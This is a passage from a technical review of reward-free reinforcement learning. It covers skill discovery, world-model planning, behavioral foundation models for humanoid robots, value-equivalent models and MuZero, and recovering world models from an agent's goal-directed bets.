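Over an episode, these rewards sum to $(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z$ because the intermediate states cancel. Each skill therefore maximizes its total reward by ending as far as possible from its start along $z$. Training cycles through following random directions, adjusting the encoder so that the agent's movements align with them, and improving the policy. Unlike HILP, METRA collects its own data.

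With only a few numbers, the encoder mostly keeps whatever takes a long time to change. For a simulated ant, two numbers can describe running in every direction without describing every leg pose. An agent that explores only for novelty may keep finding new combinations of joint angles without travelling far. Park and colleagues found that such agents failed to cover the ant's 29-dimensional state space. METRA discovered varied ways of moving for a four-legged robot and a humanoid from images alone, and Park and colleagues believe no earlier unsupervised method had done this.

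Choosing a distance also means guessing about future tasks. In a corridor of a hundred cells with a lamp that takes one step to switch, position accounts for 99 of the 100 steps between the two most distant states. An encoder that outputs one number would encode almost only position, so it would be little help in learning a later task that rewards having the lamp on.

The reward also favours certain kinds of movement. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) notes that it leads to skills in which the agent moves as fast as possible, which may be undesirable on a real robot. According to *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), the reward can also fail for repetitive movements. If the robot observes its joints but not its position in the room, a full walking cycle ends in the same observed state it began in, so the total reward is 0. That paper's method starts from recorded reference motions,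 which guide the agent towards particular kinds of skill.

METRA may also be closer to mutual-information methods than it seems. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) analyses it as a form of mutual-information skill learning. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) summarises that paper's main finding as a connection between METRA's encoder training and the contrastive learning used for goal-reaching agents.

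### Learning a model and planning later

An agent can learn a world model before it has a task, then use the model to choose its behaviour once the task arrives. Plan2Explore (2020) trained several networks to predict the next encoded state and sent the agent where their predictions disagreed. Disagreement is usually greatest where the agent has little data. Given a reward function, the agent could then learn a policy inside the model instead of in the world. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar idea to control the temperature of simulated buildings and reduce their emissions, starting with no data from them. The controller first explored where its models' predictions were least certain, then used the models to compare possible sequences of actions.

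*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares planning with policies that need no planning. Its planning agent learns by latent prediction, like RLDP, with an encoder $h$ that turns images into vectors. Two further objectives keep the encoder from mapping every image to the same vector, and one of them trains the system to infer the action that led from one state to the next.

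To reach a goal $s_g$, the agent searches for the sequence of $H$ actions with the lowest cost

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big\lVert h(s_g)-\hat z_t\big\rVert,$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the predicted vector after $t$ steps. It takes the first action and then plans again. A different task needs a different cost but no new training.

The first tests used a world of two rooms connected by one door. Each method learned from 3 million recorded transitions and then had to reach goals in the other room. In one version of the data, no recorded run passed through the door. The table gives success rates as percentages.

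| Method | Good data | No run through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation conditioned on goals | 86 | 8 |
| Contrastive | 89 | 15 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 94 | 22 |
| Hierarchical | 96 | 26 |
| HILP | 100 | 100 |
| Planning with a learned model | 80 | 34 |

Planning performed worst on good data. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it benefits less from skilful recorded behaviour because it learns only the dynamics. HILP's perfect score without recorded runs through the doorway is surprising, because the remaining runs would look the same if an invisible barrier blocked it. HILP's success must therefore depend on how the networks generalise between positions.

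The planning agent did best when data was scarce, reaching almost 50% success with a few thousand transitions. Both HILP and planning also coped with runs of 16 steps, although the longest trips take about 90. In another test, where the agent had to avoid a pursuer, Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the planner's cost and the direction of HILP's skill. The planner kept farther away from the pursuer than HILP did. This tested only one way of giving HILP the task, since HILP can also find a direction by regression on a reward.

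The methods differed most clearly on mazes with new layouts. All of them reached 100% when trained and tested on one fixed layout, but when they were trained on as few as five layouts and tested on unseen ones, only planning worked reliably. A likely reason is that the same local rules apply in every maze, such as an agent moving until it hits a wall. The places a policy eventually reaches depend on the whole layout, so a summary of long-term visits may not carry over to a new maze.

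Planning took about 100 times as long at test time as the other methods. All the tests involved a point moving through simple two-dimensional worlds with predictable results. Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to physical robots.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) extends this approach by combining models with different timescales. The coarser model's predictions become subgoals for the finer one, so the finer model doesn't have to search all the way to the goal. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) also learns from images without rewards. It compares predicted states with an encoded goal image, which limits its tasks to single-state goals.

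### Where human movement enters

Behavioral foundation models replace the search for actions with one pretrained network, usually through successor features or forward-backward (FB) representations. In 2025, Tirinzoni and colleagues applied FB to a simulated humanoid with Meta Motivo, and BFM-Zero transferred the approach to a real humanoid robot. *OMG* (2026) describes both as policies that can switch between objectives such as following a recorded motion and reaching a goal. According to *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), BFM-Zero can also adapt to a task by sampling different task vectors at test time, without changing the network.

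The task vector leaves the reward open, but training does not rely on the reward-free process alone. Both systems also use motion capture, which records how people move. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general form of this training. Instead of maximising only the predicted return $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, the policy learns to choose actions that increase

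$$F(s,a,z)^\top z+\alpha\,Q_R(s,a,z).$$

In the humanoid systems, $Q_R$ predicts an additional reward derived from the motion-capture data. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much this reward matters.

Suppose crawling would earn 10 on a new task and walking would earn 9. If $Q_R$ is 0 for crawling and 2 for walking, an agent with $\alpha=1$ prefers to walk. Walking is probably what a person wants from a robot, but it isn't the best policy for the given reward. The guarantee for exact FB representations no longer applies, because it holds only if the policy maximises the first term alone. The motion data also affects which states the agent explores, and so what its representation has to describe.

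This information is useful because most ways of moving a humanoid's joints end in a fall. But an agent trained this way is not fully task-neutral, because it learns a preference for human movement along with the dynamics. If its behaviour looks natural, that is only weak evidence that reward-free learning by itself produces abstractions that people share.

Some later systems use even more human data. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* studies pretraining a robot to reproduce recorded motions directly. *I-BFM* (2026) extends behavioral foundation models to handling objects by combining reward-free exploration with unlabelled recordings of walking and interaction with objects. Its policy can carry, push or kick an object depending on the reward it is given, without separate training for each task. Although the recordings have no task labels, they were chosen by someone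 who decided that handling objects was worth learning.

Others rely on motion capture, but Hu and colleagues avoided it because no large collection exists for four-legged robots. Without it, their simulated robot explored poorly when given random task vectors, and it dragged its feet so badly that its policies weren't suitable for a real robot. Adding a reward for natural movement reduced the dragging but made exploration worse, probably because this reward was highest when the robot stood still.

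To favour rare states, their method estimates how common each state is in the data so far, $q(s)$, and picks the robot's next target with probability proportional to

$$\big(q(s)+\epsilon\big)^{-\beta}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\beta$ controls how strongly the robot prefers rare states. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is negligible, a state that is ten times rarer is ten times as likely to become the target. Hu and colleagues believe theirs was the first deployment of FB on a real robot without an external dataset. But the method still depended on human judgement, because people chose the reward for natural movement and could select which aspects of the state to use when measuring rarity.

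### Data against algorithms

By the early 2020s, there were many pretraining methods but no common test for them. In the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark of 2021, agents trained first without rewards and then on tasks with rewards. When Park, Rybkin and Levine reviewed the field in 2023, agents that explored to find novelty or to improve a model scored highest on such benchmarks. The failures with the ant made them doubt that this success would extend to more complicated bodies.

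A test that combines pretraining with later learning can't easily separate the quality of the data from the quality of the learner. ExORL, a collection of datasets from 2022, separates the two. Exploration algorithms first collect data without task rewards. Researchers then add a chosen task's rewards to this data and train another agent on it without further interaction. According to Sobal and colleagues' summary, ordinary off-policy algorithms performed well in this setting.

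Varied data therefore removes part of the problem that special offline algorithms try to solve. An agent trained on narrow data has to guess what untried actions would do, but broader data usually includes something similar. Even among exploratory datasets, the choice strongly affected FB's scores with the four-legged robot.

ExORL has since become a standard test for zero-shot agents. Asadulaev and colleagues, for example, used 16 of its tasks to test their method for improving a task vector. The broad coverage of ExORL's data suits methods that need to learn the dynamics everywhere, but also makes the test easier than many real applications. Sobal and colleagues criticise ExORL for only comparing data from unsupervised exploration with data from agents trained on particular tasks. They therefore built 23 datasets that vary the length, quality and coverage of the runs separately.

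In a two-room world, purely random actions kept the agent close to its starting point. The greatest distance between two points in a run averaged about 10 pixels, compared with 28 when the agent tended to keep going in one direction. The goal-reaching methods did poorly on the random data because a start and a distant goal rarely appeared in the same run. HILP and planning did much better. An algorithm can therefore compensate for some weaknesses in the data, but how much depends on the weakness.

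### Poor data, missing observations and changed dynamics

Real datasets are often small and repetitive. Jeen showed that FB can overestimate values more as its data gets worse. In a simple maze, the predicted values rose as the dataset shrank or its quality fell, while the resulting policies received little reward.

When FB's own policies choose actions missing from the data, nothing corrects overestimates of those actions' values. The policies then learn to prefer the overestimated actions.

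Jeen's solution lowers the predicted values of actions that are missing from the data, for all task vectors. In one test, he removed every leftward action from the recorded data of a maze and asked the agent to reach two goals. Ordinary FB reached neither, while the cautious version reached both by combining the remaining actions. Across the ExORL tests, two cautious versions of FB outperformed the original, and their advantage grew as the dataset became smaller.

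Incomplete observations cause a different problem. When Jeen added noise to the input of the backward network $B$, the agent encoded the reward incorrectly and followed the wrong task vector. Noise in the input of the forward network $F$ and the policy made the agent misjudge its current state. Jeen gave the networks a memory of recent observations and actions so they could estimate what a single observation leaves out.

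Agents also need memory when the dynamics change, because an agent can't tell how heavy it is from a single observation but can infer it from the results of its actions. In one of Jeen's tests, agents were trained on bodies with 0.5 or 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested at the usual values, which lie between the training values, and at twice the usual values, which lie outside them.

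Grigsby and colleagues measured how badly behavioral foundation models cope with several environments at once. Their test world is a grid whose cells can be rearranged so that any two may be neighbours, which gives $81!$ arrangements for a 9×9 grid. After reward-free training on one arrangement, the agents could adapt to new rewards within six attempts, but they failed after training on several. An agent that doesn't know which arrangement it is in learns a policy that averages over all of them, and this policy may not work well in any.

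They address this with a network that reads the recent history and produces a context vector describing the current dynamics. The network learns without rewards, by inferring which action led from one state to another and predicting the encoding of the next state. The rest of the agent then treats the context vector as part of the state.

Grigsby and colleagues also tried this on a simulated humanoid, with a model built on BFM-Zero. They changed the wind and gravity and tested how closely the humanoid followed 4.6 hours of recorded motion. The table gives the average error in joint positions, so lower is better.

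| Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No changes in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Many conditions, no context | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Many conditions, context from predicting the next state | 125.3 | 149.3 |
| Many conditions, context from predicting the next encoded state | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Grigsby and colleagues use the model trained without changes as a reference for the best result under familiar conditions. Training on many conditions increased the error there by 15.5 points, and the best context method recovered 11.2 of those points. Under unfamiliar conditions, varied training reduced the error from 194.7 to 151.6, and adding context reduced it by only another 5.7.

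### Adapting after pretraining

Jeen found little benefit in continuing to train weak pretrained agents. He pretrained agents on 100,000 transitions of random behaviour, then continued training them on a full exploratory dataset. After 250,000 learning steps, they were no better than agents trained on that dataset from the beginning. When the agents collected 250,000 new transitions themselves, no method consistently improved on its starting performance.

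Finding a better task vector is often easier than changing the network. The corrections by Tu and colleagues and by Asadulaev and colleagues both work from recorded data, so neither helps if nobody can label the states in advance. For example, a user who reacts to what a robot does may be unable to label 10,000 states beforehand.

Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, let the agent find the task vector by acting. After each reward, the agent updates its regression estimate $\hat z$ of the task. It then chooses the next task vector to follow by maximising

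$$\psi(s,z)^\top\hat z+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sqrt{\psi(s,z)^\top V_t^{-1}\psi(s,z)}.$$

The first term is the return the agent expects from policy $z$, where $\psi$ contains that policy's successor features. The second term is a bonus for visiting features the agent knows little about. The matrix $V_t$ records which features the agent has already observed, and $\beta_t$ sets the size of the bonus.

If each feature marks one region of the world, $V_t$ mostly consists of visit counts. A policy that spends its time in a region with one recorded visit gets about ten times the bonus of a similar policy in a region with 100 visits. The agent thus explores using behaviour it has already learned, which can be much faster than choosing actions at random.

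Bagot and colleagues tested the method on a 9×9 grid. Searching for the best task vector by gradient steps gave unstable results, probably because the successor features were overestimated in some places. Trying several random vectors and keeping the best one worked better. Grigsby and colleagues also train the exploration behaviour. Their combined method uses known task rewards in training alongside reward-free learning, so it is not purely reward-free.

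A frozen model can also supply several solutions to one task. Bendib and colleagues searched the task vectors of pretrained agents for policies that perform well in different ways, such as walking with different patterns of foot contact. If one leg breaks, a robot with such a collection can switch to a policy that relies less on that leg. Each policy was a vector of 50 numbers, whereas the usual approach searches over all of a network's weights. On 18 tasks involving walking, mazes and a robot arm, their search matched or outperformed the usual approach, which achieved almost nothing on the hardest tasks with rare rewards. The search also reached its best results early in pretraining, well before the agent's zero-shot performance stopped improving.

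These searches can find only behaviour that the pretrained policy already contains. Bagot and colleagues consider this an advantage during exploration, because an agent whose features describe position but not speed doesn't waste time trying different speeds. But if the user's reward depends on speed, none of that agent's task vectors can express a difference in speed.

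## How each added task narrows the models that will do

An agent whose model tracks only position must track more once it is rewarded for speed, but other new tasks may require nothing more. If the agent has to get every value exactly right, we can count how much each task adds to what the model must track.

### Combining the groupings

On the ring of three cells with a lamp, the rule that preserves optimal Q-values gives three classes for the reward "be in cell 3" and two for "lamp on". An agent with one grouping for both tasks can merge two states only if they share a class in both groupings. This gives the common refinement, the coarsest grouping that keeps all the distinctions in either one. No two of the six states have the same cell and the same lamp setting, so the common refinement has six classes. Under the looser rule that preserves only the optimal action, "be in cell 3" has two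 classes, cell 3 and the other two cells together, so the common refinement has four.

If the reward can be any function of the state, merging any two states makes the value wrong for some reward, because the possible rewards include every goal of reaching a single state.

Choosing actions can take less information than predicting value. Suppose a screen on the wall shows a new random picture at every step, whatever the robot does. If the reward depends on the picture, so does the value of the current state. But the current picture doesn't affect what comes next, so the robot can ignore it when choosing an action.

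All of this depends on the state description the designer supplies. If the description contains only the cell and the lamp setting, no reward can depend on the temperature of the floor, so no task requires the agent to represent it.

### Models that give the same updates

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask the corresponding question about world models. Their starting point is the Bellman update, which planning methods such as value iteration repeat many times. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the state, it is

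$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if they give the same Bellman update for every policy in $\Pi$ and every function in $\mathcal V$. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions can use either model. Enlarging either set can remove models from the class equivalent to the true model, but never add any. The true model always remains in the class if it is among the candidates.

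Adding functions or policies does not always rule out more models. If a model's rewards are right, its update can be wrong only in the expected value of $v$ in the next state, which is linear in $v$. A model that gets this expectation right for two functions therefore gets it right for every weighted sum of them, a set called their span. Similarly, a model that is right for "always move" and "always stay" is right for any policy that mixes these two actions, so one policy per action, that always takes that action, is enough to cover all policies.

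With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a transition model has $SA$ lists of $S$ probabilities. Each list must sum to 1, which leaves $SA(S-1)$ free numbers, or 90 for the ring with its three actions. Grimm and colleagues prove that if $\Pi$ contains $m$ independent policies and $\mathcal V$ contains $k$ independent functions, the dimension of the set of equivalent transition models is at most

$$S(SA-mk).$$

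The dimension is how many numbers remain free. The table gives the bound for the ring with three policies, one for each action. The last column gives a tighter bound that applies when no weighted sum of the functions is a non-zero constant.

| Independent functions $k$ | Bound on free numbers | Tighter limit, if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 72 |
| 2 | 72 | 54 |
| 3 | 54 | 36 |
| 4 | 36 | 18 |
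| 5 | 18 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | – |

The first function seems to remove nothing because the bound doesn't account for probabilities summing to 1. Every model already gives the right expectation for a constant function, so it adds no requirement. After that, each independent function removes 18 free numbers, one for each combination of state and action. Policies matter as much as functions, because if the agent evaluates only "always move", adding functions will never constrain what the model predicts for staying or flipping the lamp.

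### Which rewards add a requirement

A noisy version of the ring shows how rewards affect this count. In this version, the wheels sometimes slip and the lamp sometimes flickers, so any action can lead to any of the six states. The probabilities for the next cell depend only on the current cell and the action, and the probabilities for the lamp's next setting depend only on its current setting and the action.

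Value iteration for "be in cell 3" then produces only functions of the cell. These functions span a three-dimensional space, so the model must have the right probabilities for the next cell, and 54 numbers stay free. A reward in cell 2 or a penalty in cell 1 also produces only functions of the cell, so adding such a task rules out no models.

The "lamp on" task produces functions of the lamp setting. These add only one dimension to the span, which already contained the constant function. The 36 numbers that stay free describe how the cell and the lamp vary together. If a power surge makes the wheels slip and the lamp flicker at the same moment, the model can treat the two events as unrelated without causing an error in either task. A reward for being in cell 3 with the lamp on can expose the mistake. When outcomes are random, a model that keeps what each of two tasks needs may still fail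 on a task that combines them.

Even adding the two old rewards together can create a new requirement. Suppose that on the original ring, with a discount factor of 0.9, the robot receives a reward of 1 at each step for being in cell 3 and another 1 for having the lamp on. The best return is 20 starting in cell 3 with the lamp on, 19 in cell 3 with it off, and 19 in cell 2 with it on. If the optimal value were a function of the cell plus a function of the lamp, the best return from cell 2 with the lamp off would be 18. It is only 17.1, because the robot can't move and flip the lamp in the same step. The optimal value function for the summed reward is therefore outside the old span.

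Without noise, the set of suitable models shrinks faster than the bound suggests. If an action is certain to lead to cell 3, a correct model must give the other cells a probability of 0. The task "be in cell 3" then leaves 18 free numbers, the probabilities that the lamp is on after each action in each state. Adding the task "lamp on" fixes all 18.

When any function of the state may be the reward, only a model with the true dynamics meets the requirement. Under a fixed policy, the value function is $Mr$, where $M$ is the successor representation and $r$ is the reward. Because $M$ is invertible, six independent rewards give six independent value functions. If the model's updates are exactly right for these functions under one policy per action, its transition probabilities must be the true ones. If the agent's networks cannot represent the true dynamics, no model they can represent meets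 the requirement.

### Getting only the values right

A model can rank policies correctly without producing correct updates for arbitrary functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers models that are right after $k$ updates instead of one, and then lets $k$ grow without limit. Repeated updates converge to the policy's value function from any starting function, so the choice of functions no longer matters. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the world.

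For one reward, many models can satisfy this condition even when the set contains every policy. Any of them is good enough for planning, because if every policy has its true value in the model, the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment. Equivalence for all deterministic policies is enough for this. Individual steps in such a model can still be wrong. In a simulated four-room world, Grimm and colleagues followed the optimal policy through one of these models and found many diagonal moves, which the environment doesn't allow, but the errors balanced out in the values.

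They also prove that if part of the state never affects the value of any policy in the set, that part can have arbitrary dynamics in the model. For the reward "be in cell 3", the lamp could flash at random in the model, but only if no policy in the set depends on the lamp. The policy "move if the lamp is on, otherwise stay" earns a different return depending on the lamp, so a model must predict the lamp to value this policy correctly. The designer can exclude such policies only by knowing beforehand that the lamp is irrelevant.

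The freedom also depends on having only one reward. A single transition model that is properly equivalent for all six single-state rewards must reproduce each policy's values under those rewards. These values are the columns of the policy's matrix $M$, which determines the transition probabilities under that policy. With one policy per action, the model again has to match the true dynamics.

Which models count as equivalent depends on the kind of objective. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with agents that care about risk. For these agents, correct expected values are not enough, because a model could replace a gamble with a guaranteed reward of the same average.

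### The case for a narrower model

Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should devote it to what planning will use, rather than to learning the full dynamics. In one of their examples, a robot at a location called home has two actions, A and B. Either action can take it back home, to the left room, or to the right room, and from either room it always returns home. The robot receives a reward of 1 each time it arrives home. Its model is too simple for this world because it must assign the same probability to home and the right room.

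The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. A value-equivalent fit tries only to match the probability of arriving at home. The table gives the probabilities of arriving at home, in the left room and in the right room. Its last column is for a second task, not part of the original example, that gives a reward of 1 for every arrival in the left room.

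| | Action A | Action B | Best for "home" | Best for "left room" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | A | A |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | B | A |
| Value-equivalent fit | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | A | B |

The value-equivalent model leads to the right choice for the home task, which it was fitted to, while the maximum-likelihood model leads to the wrong one. For the left-room task, only the maximum-likelihood model leads to the right choice. The value-equivalent model became accurate about home by assigning the left room a probability of 0 after action A, when the true probability is 0.4.

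Experiments by Grimm and colleagues support the argument about capacity. They collected transitions with random actions in three environments: catching a falling ball, crossing four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. They fitted models of restricted size, planned in them and tested the resulting policies in the real environments. In the four rooms and the ball game, value-equivalent models did better at every size and number of functions reported in the main comparison, and the advantage was largest for the most restricted models. However, each environment had only one reward, so the experiments don't test how well either kind of model works for a new task.

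*Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (2023) makes a similar case for agents that keep learning throughout their lives. It proves that planning with an exact value-equivalent partial model loses no performance, and it bounds the loss when the agent has to estimate that model from samples. These results help an agent whose future tasks all depend on the same part of the world, but they don't cover a later task that depends on a part the model leaves out.

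### What MuZero's model predicts

MuZero, which reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, is the best-known system with a model of this kind. One network encodes the observation as a vector, called the latent state. A second network takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. A third network predicts the value and a promising policy, which guide a search through possible action sequences. Training compares predicted rewards, values and policies with recorded rewards and the results of earlier searches. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the predicted transition has no explicit target.

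For a simplified version of MuZero, and under a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues prove that reducing the training loss also reduces an upper bound on the model's error in proper value equivalence. But this result covers only the agent's current policy, while their guarantee for planning requires equivalence for all deterministic policies. When they also trained MuZero to predict the values of its past policies, its median score across 57 Atari games improved slightly.

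*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures how far the model can be trusted beyond that policy, using 20 or 30 agents trained on each of three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. Over very short horizons, the model predicted the returns of the agent's own behaviour almost perfectly. Its errors grew over five to ten steps, so it was not fully equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data. The errors were larger for action sequences that the agent rarely chose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later.

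He and colleagues then removed the learned policy, which had suggested actions during the search, and replaced the learned value with random play in the model. Search helped somewhat with the pole but failed completely in the other two tasks. Restoring the policy's suggestions kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. A new reward would usually call for unfamiliar actions, so the agent would have to rely on the model where it was least accurate. He and colleagues didn't change the reward, but their results give little reason to expect such a model to serve new tasks without more training.

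Other studies found more information about the environment in the latent states. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained MuZero to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Its latent states largely reproduced the car's position and speed, with some regions stretched and others compressed, although its training targets all came from the reward. Position and speed both affect how soon the car gets out, so this result doesn't show that the agent kept structure its task didn't need. The model's predicted latent states also diverged from the encodings of the states that actually followed.

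Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained an additional network to turn latent states back into pictures of the game. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the stones were mostly right for familiar positions and stayed clear over a few predicted moves. In the Atari games, the displayed score blurred, small moving objects blurred or disappeared, and errors grew quickly beyond the five steps used in training. In Breakout, the ball was missing from the pictures, though the agent could hardly have played well without tracking it. The pictures therefore probably miss some of what the latent states contain, so the blurred score may not mean that the model dropped it as irrelevant.

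They are also not a clean test of what reward alone teaches a model, because Guei and colleagues trained the whole system to make the pictures accurate. For Atari, they also trained the predicted latent states to match the encoded ones. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong when picture accuracy had a low weight in training.

MuZero played well despite inaccurate predictions. In Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out when the search averaged values over many positions. More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

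### How close is close enough

Counting free numbers gives every independent function equal weight, however little depends on it. Suppose a task on the ring gives a reward of 1 for being in cell 3 and 0.001 for having the lamp on. An exact model must now predict the lamp. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the lamp contributes at most 0.01 to a return of about 10, so a robot that ignores it loses very little. The set of suitable models shrinks to the true dynamics only if the agent needs exact equivalence on a complete set of functions.

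If small errors are acceptable but the guarantee must cover every bounded reward, the model must still be close to the true one. Suppose its rewards are correct and its Bellman updates are off by at most $\delta$ for every function with values between −1 and 1. Then, for each state and action, the absolute differences between its transition probabilities and the true ones add up to at most $\delta/\gamma$. The acceptable models form a small region around the true one instead of a single point.

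Closeness is also enough for good behaviour, although the guarantee is weak. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers an agent that looks one step ahead in its model and uses a value function for everything after that. Let the probability differences add up to at most $\alpha$ for every state and action, and let the immediate rewards be off by at most $\alpha$ too. If the value function is exact, the loss is at most

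$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\gamma\,\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{2}\Big).$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, a discount factor of 0.9 and values between 0 and 10, this allows a loss of 1.1.

Large errors in a model's transitions can be harmless if the agent needs only a few values. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) analyses a planner that tries each action once in its model and then follows a fixed policy. In the paper's bound, the model's contribution to the loss depends on the average error in that policy's values, so transition errors that cancel out in those values do no harm.

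The choice between average and worst-case performance matters just as much when the tasks are unknown. Suppose 99 of 100 equally likely tasks depend only on the robot's position, and the other gives a reward of 1 for every step with the lamp on. A robot that starts with the lamp off and has no model of it may score 0 on that task instead of 9, but this lowers its average over all 100 tasks by only 0.09. A designer can therefore leave the lamp out of the model if good average performance is enough, but has to include it to guarantee good performance on every task.

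## Recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour

A designer can choose what to leave out of a world model only if the agent has a separate model. Many agents don't have one. For example, a policy network trained without a model takes in the situation and a goal and returns an action. Richens and colleagues proved that the behaviour of such an agent still determines an approximate world model, as long as the agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals. Their proof gives a procedure that queries the agent and recovers the model from its choices alone.

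### The agents and goals it covers

The theorem concerns a reward-free process with finitely many states and at least two actions. The dynamics stay the same over time, and the agent observes the full state. The process is also communicating, meaning that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

As with the maintenance robot, a goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. Each sub-goal must hold now, at the next step or eventually. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

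The agent is deterministic, so it returns one action for each goal and history. Its failure rate $\delta$ limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$, it must satisfy

$$\Pr(\psi\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\psi\mid\pi').$$

If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.6 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.54. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

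### A bet on ten tries

Suppose the wheels of the robot on the lampless ring sometimes slip, so that in cell 1 the action "move" takes it to cell 2 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it is. To find this probability, an observer starts the robot in cell 3 and gives it a goal with two alternatives. Both require the robot to try the move from cell 1 ten times after its first action. The robot meets the goal if its first action is "stay" and at most $k$ of the tries succeed, or if its first action is "move" and more than $k$ succeed.

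The robot has no deadline and can always return to cell 1, so it can always complete the ten tries. Only the number of successes is random, with the same distribution as the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. The robot's first action is therefore a bet on that number.

| $k$ | Probability of at most $k$ successes | Probability of more than $k$ | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
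| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The observer raises $k$ from 0 until the robot changes its bet. A perfect agent changes at $k = 7$. Subtracting a half from this and dividing by the number of tries gives an estimate of 0.65, close to the true 0.7.

An imperfect agent may take the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the better one. With $\delta=0.1$, no worse bet in the table meets this condition, so the agent still switches at $k=7$. With $\delta=0.5$, either bet is acceptable when $k$ is 6 or 7, so the agent can switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.55 and 0.75.

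Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from sensing and reacting. A purely reactive robot could carry out the ten tries, but it must bet before the first one, when it has nothing to react to.

### How accurate the estimate is

With $m$ tries and a success probability of $p$, the average number of successes is $mp$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{mp(1-p)}$. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent changes its bet within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the average. Dividing by $m$ turns this into a limit on the error in the estimated probability. Since $m$ tries make a goal of depth $n=2m+1$, the limit is

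$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $\delta=0.1$ and $p=0.5$, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 (50 tries) and at most 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Reducing this bound tenfold therefore requires goals about a hundred times as deep. For nearly perfect agents and deep goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt n+1/n$.

The bound is useful even for very poor agents. With a failure rate of 0.9, the agent only has to achieve a tenth of the best success probability, yet at depth 10,001 its bets still determine $p$ to within about 0.022. With thousands of tries, the worse bet is almost certain to fail unless $k$ is close to the average, so otherwise the agent must choose the better bet to meet even this low standard.

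The recovered model may leave out rare events, such as a fall down a staircase. For $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error limit at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than $p$. Even a perfect agent's bets would not reveal such an event. An event with a probability of 0.01 has about a 60% chance of never happening in 50 tries, so the agent bets on "at most 0", just as it would if the event were impossible. It makes the same bets for any probability up to about 0.014.

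### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The test used simpler bets, on whether the agent would see a run of successes or a run of failures. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

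| Depth setting | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition and the error bound guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, though. Richens and colleagues measured the deepest goals that each agent could handle with an average shortfall of 4%, and the error in the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth.

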